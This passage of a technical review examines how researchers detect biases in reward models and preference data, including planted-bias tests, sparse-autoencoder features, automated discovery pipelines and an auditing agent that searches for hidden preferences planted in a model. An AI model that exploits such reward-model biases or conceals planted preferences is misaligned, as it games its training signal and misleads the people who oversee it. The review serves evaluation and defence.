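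Findeis and colleagues scored each rule separately when they used the method to look for biases in human data. The rule of choosing the answer with a numbered list agreed with 73% of the relevant labels in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human comparisons. Scoring rules separately has the same weakness as regressing on the marker alone, because if answers with lists are also longer or more complete, the 73% includes the effect of those differences. Findeis and colleagues suggest adding a regression to weigh the rules, and they warn that several different constitutions can explain the same data equally well. They also caution that a bias missing from the list of rules may still be present in the data.

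*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) showed that these scores also depend on the language model that applies the rules. It gave the model a constitution of unrelated values, such as preferring cats to dogs. On a synthetic dataset where many rejected answers were harmful, the model still reproduced 62.5% of the labels, compared with 92% to 94% for constitutions extracted from the data. The model's own tendency to reject harmful answers probably explains why it scored above the 50% expected by chance.

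Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, kept the rules fixed and changed how they were combined. A language model that read the whole list agreed with a majority vote among the individual rules on only 73% of pairs. A low reconstruction score can therefore mean that the method missed the planted preference or that the judge applied a correct rule badly. A grader has to compare the rules themselves with the planted preference to measure recovery.

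### Features learned from preference pairs

Movva and colleagues posted *What's in My Human Feedback?* in October 2025 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their method combines automatic feature-finding with regression. It finds features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to turn a vector into a list of feature values, nearly all zero, and then rebuild the vector accurately from that list. The hope is that each feature will represent one recognisable concept.

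For each preference pair, Movva and colleagues convert both answers into embeddings, vectors of 1,536 numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other. The autoencoder learns to encode this difference with 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. GPT-5 then describes in a few words how the answers differ in five pairs where a feature is strongly active. The researchers check this description by having a smaller model apply it to 300 other pairs. They keep the feature only if the smaller model's judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values.

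The last step is a logistic regression on the preference labels:

P(A is chosen) = sigmoid(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the feature's value for the pair and ℓ is the difference in word count. The control for length is the same repair as in the worked example, and it has a visible effect: without it, features that resemble length appear among the preferences. But each regression contains only one feature besides length, so the other 31 are omitted variables.

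In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the pairs and found that the sustainable option was often irrelevant, as when a user asked for elegant outfits and got advice on renting clothes. The annotators probably objected to the irrelevance. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalise sustainability itself, so the finding is a useful warning even if it misdescribes the annotators.

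The researchers validated their features in several ways:

- **Prediction.** The features predicted labels with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data and 0.5 for guessing. The gap varied widely. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's gain over guessing on votes from Chatbot Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harm.
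- **Annotators' explanations.** For 5,000 pairs, a language model compared the active features with the reasons that annotators had written. At least one of the four active features matched 60.4% of the time, against 33.3% for four random inactive ones.
- **Outside ratings.** Three machine-learning researchers who were not involved in the study rated 47 predictive features. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful.
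- **Comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI.** Each method supplied ten features for each of five datasets. After controlling for length and for the method's other features, 43 of the 50 from the autoencoder predicted the labels significantly, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI.

None of these checks used a planted preference, so they provide no recovery rate or false-positive rate. A significant coefficient alone does not count as a hit, because in the worked example the marker also has a significant coefficient in the clean control. The annotators' explanations are not conclusive either, because people often misreport the reasons for their choices.

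Movva and colleagues came closest to planting a bias when they tried to repair a dataset. The strongest preference in the Chatbot Arena data was against refusals, often when the other answer was unsafe. They reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was most active and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% without the change, and its performance on other questions stayed about the same. The feature had therefore identified labels that affected the reward model's behavior. The researchers knew exactly which labels they had changed, so running the diagnostic again on the altered data would have tested whether it could recover a known change.

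### Sparse autoencoders tested on known features

A regression can only use the features that the autoencoder finds, so it matters whether those include the real ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, called these the true features, and made each data point by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four popular autoencoder designs, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

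| Design | Explained variance, equal frequency | Features recovered | Explained variance, varied frequency | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 0.67 | almost none | about 0.71 | 7–9% |
| TopK | – | 99.9% | about 0.71 | 43% |

Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the data, with 1 being perfect. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK rebuilt the data reasonably well but found only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK succeeded in the same setting, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to its stricter limit on how many features can be active in each data point. The other designs enforce sparsity more loosely, so they can more easily find a different set of features that rebuilds the data about as well.

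When frequencies varied, as they do in real text, all four designs found mainly the most common features. The frequencies ranged from about 0.0003% to 6% of data points, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the designs had found features strictly in order of frequency, those that found 7–9% of the features would have missed everything rarer than about 3%. TopK would have missed everything rarer than about 0.09%.

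Choosing features by how well they reconstruct the data can even select the wrong ones. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained an autoencoder on a small artificial example where the true features were known, but allowed it too few active features. The autoencoder learned mixtures of the true features, and these reconstructed the data better than the true features did under the same limit.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others occur only when a broader one does, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 features, so it can represent at most a quarter of the true ones individually. The smaller size is deliberate, because autoencoders for real language models also have fewer features than the number of concepts they would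 need to cover.

None of the autoencoder designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested was perfect. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn to rebuild the data both from the full list of features and from smaller groups nested within it, matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit, which picks its active features one at a time, rebuilt the data well without learning the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound because its data have exactly the structure that autoencoders assume, so a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model.

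Easy-to-read descriptions are weak evidence too. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activity of real language models while keeping part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and came equally close on tests of detecting and editing concepts. Movva and colleagues compared their autoencoder with simpler alternatives. On average, 19.6 of its 32 features had reliable descriptions, compared with 12.7 for the raw embedding dimensions with the highest variance. An autoencoder with frozen random parts would be a harder comparison.

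### Finding a rare planted marker

Movva and colleagues use a Matryoshka BatchTopK autoencoder, which combines two of the designs that did badly in the artificial tests. Those test results do not transfer directly, because this autoencoder has only 32 features for 1,536 dimensions and is not designed to separate thousands of crowded directions. It also finds some rare features, including one from Chatbot Arena, active in 1% of pairs, for failing to follow an instruction to answer in a single word. But that failure changes the whole answer, while a planted opening phrase changes only a few words of a long answer and may barely change its embedding.

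A stronger bias would not make the marker easier to find, because the autoencoder learns its features from the answers alone, without labels or scores. Raising the bonus for a phrase from 1 point to 10 leaves the text unchanged, so the autoencoder is just as likely to miss it. An autoencoder trained on the reward model's internal activity might do better, since a network that rewards a phrase must represent it in some way.

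If the autoencoder isolated the marker, the regression would detect it easily. For example, if 1% of 100,000 pairs differ in the marker, and relabelling makes the marked answer win 75% of those 1,000 pairs, the fitted weight is 1.10 with a standard error of 0.07. A more likely failure is that the autoencoder absorbs the marker into a broader feature. If a feature for friendly openings responds equally often to ten kinds of phrase, one of which is the planted marker, its average effect is about 0.11. The regression might then show a slight preference for friendliness, which a strict grader would count as a miss.

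Movva and colleagues rescale every feature to a standard deviation of 1 before ranking features by their coefficients. If a fraction f of pairs have a marker in only one answer, and it appears equally often in either answer, rescaling multiplies the marker's weight by √f. A weight of 1.10 becomes 0.78 when half the pairs differ in the marker and 0.11 when 1% do. This is a sensible way to rank features by their overall influence on a dataset, but it pushes a strong, rare bias far down the list.

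A larger autoencoder is more likely to pick up rare markers. On Community Alignment, going from 32 to 128 features increased the number of distinct, well-described ones from 24 to 72. Across all the datasets tested, larger autoencoders did not predict the labels any better, so a researcher choosing the size by predictive accuracy would have no reason to look for the extra features. Training on more data may also help. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that separate training runs agreed more closely on individual features with more data, and that the usual performance measures did not reveal this.

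Scoring the method's stages separately can show which one fails, which a single pass-or-fail grade would not. With a marker planted in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of pairs, an experimenter can check whether the values of any autoencoder feature track the marker, whether the language model's description mentions the marker, and whether the regression coefficient matches the true effect.

### Using autoencoders to propose hypotheses

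In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that most of the recent poor results for sparse autoencoders come from tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance. In one comparison, on 113 tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a classifier that used autoencoder features did no better than one that used the language model's original representations. This is expected, because the autoencoder reconstructs those representations imperfectly and loses information. But the alternatives require the researcher to specify a concept first, while an autoencoder can produce a list of candidate concepts that nobody had thought of.

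This is a reasonable defence for bias diagnostics. A proposal can be valuable even if the method behind it misses most of the true features, because the tester can check the proposal separately. For example, if the autoencoder's proposal is that a reward model favours a certain closing phrase, a script can add the phrase to 1,000 answers and measure the change in score. False alarms then waste some computing time but do little harm.

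This defence does not cover the features an autoencoder misses. The autoencoders in Korznikov and colleagues' test were also not given the artificial features in advance, and three of the four designs missed more than 90% of them. A developer can investigate the candidates on the list, but cannot take a short list as evidence that the reward model has few biases.

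## Automated discovery tested on injected and known biases, 2026

A language model can propose candidate biases without an autoencoder, by reading answers alongside the scores a reward model gave them. Wang and colleagues built their discovery pipeline on this idea and tested its first step by injecting known biases into a reward model.

### How the pipeline searches

For each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, six language models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters answer a set of prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and the search then has five steps:

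1. Propose. A language model reads several answers to one prompt, sorted by score, and lists features that are more common among the high-scoring ones. The researchers reverse the scores it sees, so that it looks for undesirable features. The pipeline merges similar proposals and keeps 64.
2. Measure. A language model adds each feature to sampled answers. The pipeline records the average change in the reward model's score, and how often a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature.
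3. Select. The pipeline keeps the 16 candidates that best combine a large rise in score with a low win rate from the judge.
4. Mutate. A language model writes four variations on each survivor, and the pipeline measures and selects again. After five rounds of measurement it keeps 10 candidates.
5. Validate. The researchers measure the remaining candidates on prompts that the search never used, with rewriters from three companies.

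One search therefore tests up to 320 candidates (64 initial ones and 256 variations), or up to 6,400 over the 20 topics. The judge helps distinguish biases from reasonable preferences. If the reward model favours a feature that the judge disfavours, the reward model is probably wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the rounds of mutation help by comparing searches with one, three and five rounds, keeping the number of candidates at 320. The five-round search did best overall on a measure that adds up the strengths of the biases found and discounts those that resemble each other. However, they ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any biases to compare. The measure also does not show what share of the existing biases each search found.

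### The recall test

To measure recall, Wang and colleagues injected three features that a text search can detect: an affirmative opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and bulleted or numbered lists. They used the same ordinary reward model as both the reward model and the judge. For answers with the feature, they added b points to the reward model's score and subtracted b points from the judge's. They also added random noise from a bell curve of spread a to both scores, to imitate the effect of features unknown to the tester. They then checked whether the proposal step proposed the injected feature.

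For the affirmative opening, they held b fixed and varied a so that the ratio b/a ranged from near 0 to 1. The proposal step still produced relevant features at very low ratios. They then used all three features on different topics to vary the share of sampled answers with the feature from very low to very high. Success was highest when the sample included many answers with the feature and many without it.

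Each point in both experiments comes from ten runs, so the error bars are wide. They are Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate the range of a true rate from a small number of trials.

| Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

Ten runs per condition can distinguish a method that nearly always works from one that nearly always fails, but they can't reliably detect much smaller differences. Even if two conditions had the same true success rate, eight successes in one and five in the other could easily occur by chance (p = 0.35 by Fisher's exact test). If the true rates were 80% and 50%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 40 runs per condition.

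These details come from the February 2026 version of the work, which states that injected biases validate the recall of the pipeline. Wang and colleagues repeat this statement in their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML. In the abstract of a version listed at ICLR 2026, they report the same discoveries but do not mention injected biases or recall. The test covers only the proposal step, so "the recall of the pipeline" is too broad.

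### Detection or a lucky guess

The low-signal result is the most puzzling. Wang and colleagues take it to suggest that the proposal step doesn't only propose features that separate high-scoring from low-scoring answers. That seems right, but it also makes the success rate hard to interpret as recall, because a diagnostic that proposes a bias without using the scores has not detected it.

Suppose a feature adds b to an answer's score and the only other influence on the score is noise with standard deviation a. An answer with the feature then beats one without it with probability Φ(b / (a√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 76% when b/a is 1, 64% when b/a is 0.5 and 53% when b/a is 0.1. At 0.1, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires roughly 1,600 answers with the feature and as many without it. A language model that reads several answers at a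 time therefore has almost no evidence of the bias. In practice, the reward model's own scores also vary, which makes detection even harder.

The three features are also easy to guess. Affirmative openings, headers and lists are among the best-known features of language model writing, and earlier studies had reported that reward models favour certain formats. A language model asked to list undesirable features of chatbot answers could well name all three without seeing any scores.

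Running the test with b = 0 would show how often this happens. If the proposal step names affirmative openings in six runs out of ten with no bonus at all, eight out of ten with a bonus is much less impressive. In the simplest model, the step detects the bias with probability d and otherwise guesses it with probability g. The success rate is then s = d + (1 − d)g, so

d = (s − g) / (1 − g).

With s at 80% and g at 60%, the step detects the bias only half the time. With g at 80%, it detects nothing.

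Even when b is zero, the discovery method may propose the feature because the original reward model may already score affirmative openings higher or lower. A second control is to shuffle the scores among the answers to each prompt, which breaks any connection between features and scores, so proposals based on the shuffled scores are guesses. If the method proposes the feature more often with the unshuffled scores at b = 0, the reward model probably has a natural bias involving it.

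The effect of frequency also doesn't show whether the method uses the scores. Detection worked best for features in the middle of the frequency range. A method that compares high-scoring and low-scoring answers should produce this pattern, because it needs to see answers both with and without the feature. With eight answers to a prompt, the chance of seeing at least one of each is 99% if half of all answers have the feature, 34% if 5% do and 8% if 1% do. But a language model that ignored the scores would also be more likely to mention a feature that visibly varies from answer to answer than one that every answer has or none does.

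Guessing would be less of a problem with a less obvious marker. An experimenter could give the bonus to answers that contain a semicolon or name a day of the week, after choosing prompts on which a fair share of answers do so. Few language models would suggest such a marker unprompted, and a text search can still detect it exactly.

### What happens after the proposal

Later rounds of the search can discard correct proposals. If the proposal step finds 80% of the biases and each of five rounds keeps 95% of those it receives, the pipeline ends up with 62% of all the biases. Later rounds can also add biases that the proposal step missed, so the recall of the whole search can be higher or lower than the proposal step's success rate.

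Wang and colleagues' own discoveries show how much the later rounds can matter. Of the 17 final candidates, five appeared in 0.0% of the sampled answers, including triple spaces between words and the closing phrase "Hope this helps!". The frequency experiment suggests that the proposal step should have almost no chance of finding such features by comparing answers. They must have come from guesses or from variations on earlier proposals, as extra spacing came from a proposal about typos. The recall test is therefore weak evidence of how the pipeline found some of its most interesting biases.

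The judge also makes it harder to run the full pipeline on a planted bias. In the recall test, the second copy of the reward model penalised the injected feature by design. A real judge may not penalise a harmless marker, such as a fixed opening phrase, so the selection step can discard the marker even if the reward model strongly rewards it. An experimenter would have to plant something that the judge penalises, or score the search results both before and after the judge evaluates them.

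The injected biases were also score offsets, so the test does not cover biases that a reward model learns from data.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the pipeline probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive biases. The test gives this some support, at least for features as familiar as lists and headers, since guessing a bias correctly still gets it measured, but not for unfamiliar or rare biases.

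### Precision when few candidates are real

Wrong guesses by a discovery method do little harm only if later steps can reject them. Suppose a search tests 100 candidates, of which 5 are real biases, with a recovery rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. On average, it reports 4 of the real biases and 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 of the other candidates. The table keeps the recovery rate at 80% and varies the other numbers.

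| Candidates | Real biases | False-positive rate | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 4 | 4.75 | 46% |
| 320 | 5 | 5% | 4 | 15.75 | 20% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.5% | 4 | 0.48 | 89% |
| 100 | 50 | 5% | 40 | 2.5 | 94% |

A wider search with the same number of real biases produces more false reports. In the last row, half the candidates are biases the experimenter planted. The diagnostic is no better than in the first row, but its precision is twice as high. Precision measured in a planted-bias test therefore does not apply to an ordinary reward model. The recovery rate and the false-positive rate transfer better, and a developer can combine them with a guess about how many candidates are real to estimate precision.

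Repeating each test on fresh data removes most chance findings. A candidate with no effect passes two independent tests at the 5% level 0.25% of the time, so the 95 false candidates in the first row would yield about 0.24 false reports. The 5 real biases would yield 3.2 true reports, because each has to pass twice. Precision rises from 46% to 93%, but the recovery rate falls.

### How many clean controls are enough

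If a diagnostic falsely reports the marker in a fraction f of clean controls, the chance of no false alarms in n controls is (1 − f)ⁿ. For 20 controls, this chance is about 5% when f is 14%, so a run of 20 without a false alarm establishes with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below about 14%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 controls without a false alarm, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

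Training 299 reward models would be expensive. Checking many decoy markers in each control is a cheaper way to collect evidence. Twenty controls with 15 decoys each give 300 checks, which would bring the limit to about 1% if the checks were independent.

The decoy checks will be independent only if false alarms arise by chance. If a rewriter improves the wording whenever it adds a certain decoy, that decoy will produce the same false alarm in every control, and 300 checks of 15 decoys will then give little more information than 15 checks. Using different decoys in different controls helps. The experimenter should also set a smallest effect worth reporting, since any inserted phrase may change a score slightly, and a large enough sample will make even a tiny change statistically significant.

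The false-positive rate per control also differs from the rate per candidate. A diagnostic that tests 100 harmless candidates on each control, with a false-positive rate of 0.15% per candidate, will raise at least one false alarm on about 14% of the controls. A reported rate is therefore nearly useless unless it is labeled as per control or per candidate.

### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni correction, one of two common ways to tighten a significance threshold when a search tests many candidates, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 100 candidates and an overall level of 5%, each candidate needs a p-value below 0.0005. The chance of even one false report is then at most 5%, provided the p-values are valid.

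The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false reports among all reports. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kα/m, and reports the first k candidates. Take m = 100, α = 5% and these smallest p-values:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Below Bonferroni's 0.0005? |
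|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.0008 | 0.0015 | no |
| 4 | 0.0014 | 0.0020 | no |
| 5 | 0.0040 | 0.0025 | no |

If all later p-values are also above their limits, Bonferroni gives two candidates and Benjamini–Hochberg gives four. Bonferroni suits a final list that a developer will act on without further checks, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits an intermediate list, where it is acceptable to include a few false entries in order to miss fewer real ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent and under some kinds of positive dependence.

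Wang and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction for their final list. They measured the 17 candidates on unseen prompts with each of the three rewriters and required at least two rewriters to show the effect. To test this, they doubled the second-smallest of the three p-values, multiplied the result by 17 and called the effect significant if the product was below 0.01. They tested the reward model's preference and the judge's dislike separately. Because the prompts were new, they only had to correct for 17 tests. If they had reused the prompts from the search, they would have had to correct for all the candidates the search had discarded, up to 6,400 of them.

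| | Judge significantly prefers answers without the feature | No significant dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model significantly favours the feature | 10 | 3 |
| No significant effect on the reward model | 2 | 2 |

Ten of the 17 candidates from the long search passed both tests. The seven failures show why fresh data matter. A search that keeps the most extreme of many noisy measurements tends to keep some that were extreme by luck.

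The seven are false alarms in different senses. The reward model scored answers about 0.9 points higher when they ended with "Hope this helps!", whichever rewriter added the phrase, and the judge preferred each version exactly half the time. A reward model that rewards a phrase that makes no difference to quality is biased by most definitions. The candidate failed because Wang and colleagues were looking for features that the judge dislikes. If the task were to find every feature that moves the score, 13 of the 17 candidates would pass.

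Requiring two rewriters removed a more serious error. Long, multi-sentence bullets in lists of TikTok ideas raised the score by 6.37 points when GPT-5-mini wrote them, the largest effect in the results. The increase was only 0.27 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.99 with Grok 4.1 Fast. With GPT-5-mini alone, this would have looked like the strongest bias. GPT-5-mini's rewrites produced the highest of the three estimates for 12 of the 17 candidates, so they may have been changing something else that raises the score.

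The requirement is lenient in other cases. Encouraging a conspiracy theorist to document observations counts among the ten even though it lowered the score by 0.17 points with one of the three rewriters. It raised the score by 1.73 and 2.08 points with the other two.

### Known natural biases as a positive control

Researchers can look for natural biases established by earlier studies instead of planting their own. Ravuru and Srivastava did this with text classifiers in August 2026, using their pipeline UNMASK.

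A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The pipeline removes duplicates, repairs faulty code, and runs every pattern on 5,000 examples. It tests each pattern-label pair with Fisher's exact test, applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and keeps only pairs that remain significant on held-out examples. It also drops patterns that are so common within a label that they look like part of its definition.

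The pipeline then runs up to two tests of the classifier for each remaining pattern. The first takes examples that have the pattern but a different correct label, and checks whether the classifier wrongly predicts the associated label more often on them than on examples without the pattern. If the pattern passes, GPT-4o edits the text to remove it while preserving the meaning. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the meaning. The pattern counts as verified if removing it significantly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.

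On sentence pairs, Ravuru and Srivastava verified nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. These included two well-documented shortcuts, negation and word overlap between the sentences. RoBERTa did not respond to the patterns associated with contradiction that BERT relied on.

The researchers also ran the pipeline on sentiment classifiers as a negative case. Some patterns correlated with the labels in the data, but the pipeline did not verify that the classifiers used any of them. The researchers tried correcting the classifiers for these patterns anyway, but it did not help, as one would expect if the classifiers were not using them.

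The result of zero for the sentiment classifiers is encouraging evidence on false positives, but it is not a clean control because the classifiers may use surface patterns that the method missed. Word overlap and negation are well-known biases that GPT-4o and similar models have probably read about, so finding them again is weak evidence that the method can find patterns nobody has described. The later tests keep wrong guesses from lowering precision, but they cannot add a pattern that the language model failed to propose.

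The verification could also produce false positives because, when several patterns occur in one text, GPT-4o by default removes them together, and the pipeline attributes the effect to each pattern whose code confirms its removal. If a classifier uses "never" and ignores exclamation marks, but the two often appear together, removing both lowers the probability and the exclamation mark is wrongly counted as a cause. For comments labelled for toxicity, Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a stricter version that removes one pattern and preserves the others. In a planted-bias test, a decoy that often appears with the marker would expose this error.

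Because they use code, nobody has to judge whether a description in words matches the planted marker. The experimenter can run the code for the marker and the code for the proposed pattern on the same answers, then divide the number of answers that satisfy both by the number that satisfy at least one. If the marker occurs in 100 answers, the proposed pattern in 120 and both in 90, the overlap is 90/130, or 69%. The experimenter can fix the required overlap before seeing any results. This method works for phrases and formatting but not for flattery or vagueness, which are hard to express in code.

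Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the proposal and data-testing stages on RewardBench 2 and did no causal check on a reward model. The counterexample check would be easy to adapt. For each pattern, a tester would take pairs in which only the worse answer has the pattern and see whether the reward model misranks them more often than other pairs of similar difficulty.

### Testing each feature in both directions

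The two-way filter of He and colleagues, from September 2026, adds a feature to one answer and removes it from another, which catches a common side effect of rewriting. Suppose every rewrite adds 0.5 points by tidying the prose, and the feature itself has no effect. A one-way test would show a bias because adding the feature raises the score by 0.5. The proposed bias fails the two-way test because removing the feature also raises the score by 0.5. But the same side effect can make the filter reject real biases. If the feature is worth 0.3 points, removing it changes the score by −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2, so the filter rejects it.

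The team used the filter for training as well as for evaluation. They had a language model learn to prefer proposals that passed in both directions to those that did not. For the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM and an explainer with 4 billion parameters, the results were:

| Proposals from | Pass when added | Pass when removed | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier method with fixed attributes | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
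| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Explainer before training on the filter | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Explainer after training on the filter | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

The last figure, 48.4%, can overstate the share of proposals that name real effects, because the filter looks at the direction of the change, and a feature with no effect can move the score in the right direction by luck. If rewriting such a feature raised or lowered the score at random, it would pass each test half the time and both tests a quarter of the time. If 30% of the proposals were real and always passed, while the other 70% passed at random, 65% would pass when added and 47.5% would pass both tests. These rates are close to the observed 65.3% and 48.4%, though the observed rate for removal is lower than this model predicts. In this example, only 63% of the proposals that passed both tests would be real.

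The earlier method's proposals passed both tests less than a quarter of the time, so a coin flip is not a good model for every kind of proposal. The pass rate of useless features is unknown, but it would be easy to measure by running the filter on decoys or on proposals taken from unrelated pairs of answers. Requiring the same result on several pairs would also help, since a useless feature that passes on one pair 25% of the time would pass on three independent pairs only 1.6% of the time.

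Training the explainer on the filter adds another risk. Its pass rate can rise because it describes real preferences, or because it describes features that the rewriter handles in a way the reward model happens to like. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by planting a bias in the reward model and checking whether training makes the explainer name the marker more often on pairs where the marker decided the ranking.

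### A bias that nobody planted

Audits of whole language models can produce persistent false alarms. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model a hidden preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta. They trained it to imitate a copy of itself that was instructed to name the owl, or Fanta, as its favourite. The training text consisted of number sequences, so it never mentioned either. Petri, an auditing agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model in 30 separate sessions. It was told that the model had a planted preference, but not what the preference was.

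Petri identified the owl preference in 37% of sessions and the Fanta preference in 33%. In about 25% of sessions with both the owl and the Fanta models, the auditor concluded that the model had a bias in favour of nuclear energy, which Talaei and colleagues had not planted. This was the auditor's only conclusion in about 60% of those sessions.

A developer who accepted any bias reported in at least one session would almost certainly accept this one. With a 25% chance of a report per session, the chance of at least one is 94% in 10 independent sessions and 99.98% in 30. Talaei and colleagues therefore give the share of sessions that recover the planted preference.

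Counting sessions works less well for someone who does not know which preference was planted. Owls would appear in 37% of sessions and nuclear energy in about 25%, and with only 30 sessions, the interval around 37% runs from 22% to 54%, which includes 25%. Talaei and colleagues' method makes the planted preference easier to pick out. They train a small add-on to the original Llama model to imitate the suspect model. The add-on is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it exaggerates the most consistent one. Petri then found the owl preference in 70% of sessions and the Fanta preference in all of them.

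It is unclear whether the nuclear-energy report is strictly a false alarm. The original Llama model may already favor nuclear energy, in which case the auditor found a natural bias. Or Claude Haiku 4.5, which was told to find a preference that supposedly exists, may tend to report this one. Auditing the original model would show whether the report depends on the planting, but it would not distinguish these two explanations, because under both the report should appear without the planting. A tester could distinguish them by asking the original model directly about energy sources many times and by running the same auditor on unrelated models. If the auditor reports a preference for nuclear energy in all of them, the report probably comes from the auditor's own tendency.

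The same check applies to the proposal step of Wang and colleagues, whose instructions also assume there are undesirable features to find. Requiring agreement between repeated runs removes proposals that arise by chance, but proposals that the language model tends to make whatever the data will recur across runs.

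## Whether planted biases resemble natural ones, 2025 and 2026

A diagnostic can find every planted phrase and still miss the biases that reward models learn in ordinary training. How well a test result carries over to these natural biases depends on how similar the planted ones are to them. The two can differ in at least six ways, which the table illustrates with the most common planted marker, a fixed opening phrase.

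| | Fixed opening phrase | Natural biases |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | often large, because the phrase rarely or never loses | from slight to large; the sign can differ between models |
| Frequency | whatever the experimenter chooses | from very common features to ones that almost never occur |
| Ease of description | an exact string | from "uses lists" to a writing style with no name |
| Dependence on the prompt | usually none | can reverse from one topic to another |
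| Overlap with real quality | usually none | often considerable |
| Representation in the network | probably simple | sometimes simple, sometimes entangled with useful signals |

### Small imbalances in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues made the most direct attempt to trace natural biases to their source. They tested four reward models trained on the same public collection of preference data. For each of five features (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), they used RATE's double rewriting to make pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. People then judged 100 pairs per feature. The reward models disagreed with the majority of judges on more than half of the vagueness and jargon pairs, but on only about 15% of the structure pairs.

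The researchers also counted the features in 2,500 of the training pairs. The imbalance for jargon was smaller than the one for list formatting. When only one answer had jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.09 and a weight of 0.18 points under the relabelling formula. This imbalance is also uncertain. If 500 of the 2,500 pairs differed in jargon, the standard error would be 2.2 percentage points, and the result would be only two standard errors from an even split.

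One of the two features on which reward models and people disagreed most had only a slight imbalance in the training labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify subtle patterns in the data. That may be right, but a weak preference can also produce a high disagreement rate, because the rate measures how often a reward model prefers the version with the feature, not by how many points. If two versions differ only in jargon and the reward model adds 0.18 points for jargon, the version with jargon scores higher in every comparison. If other differences between the versions shift the gap in scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, the version with jargon scores higher in 57% of comparisons.

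They tried to reduce these biases by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had the feature and the chosen one did not. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, two features that the reward models had not favoured more than people did. These results show that preference data can change the biases, but the biases did not necessarily come from the original labels.

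A phrase that appears only in chosen answers gives a reward model a much clearer signal than jargon did. To imitate jargon, a planted marker would have to be in the chosen answer in only 54 or 55 of every 100 pairs where just one answer contains it. The experimenter would need about 1,000 such pairs to reliably distinguish an imbalance this small from chance.

Some correlations in real preference data are strong, however. In the safety questions of RewardBench 2, Ravuru and Srivastava found that apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 and predicted the label perfectly. This resembles a planted marker that appears only in preferred responses, except that refusing a harmful request is often the better answer. RewardBench 2 is also a test set, and training data may not contain a pattern this clean.

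Bias strength is hard to compare across reward models because their scores have different scales. Fein and colleagues found that the average gap between chosen and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 was 2.81 points for a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI and 10.68 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. A marker that changes the score by 1 point therefore has an effect equal to 36% of the average gap in the first model and 9% in the second. To plant a bias of realistic strength, an experimenter should match the size of natural biases as a fraction of this gap.

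### A preference that reverses with the topic

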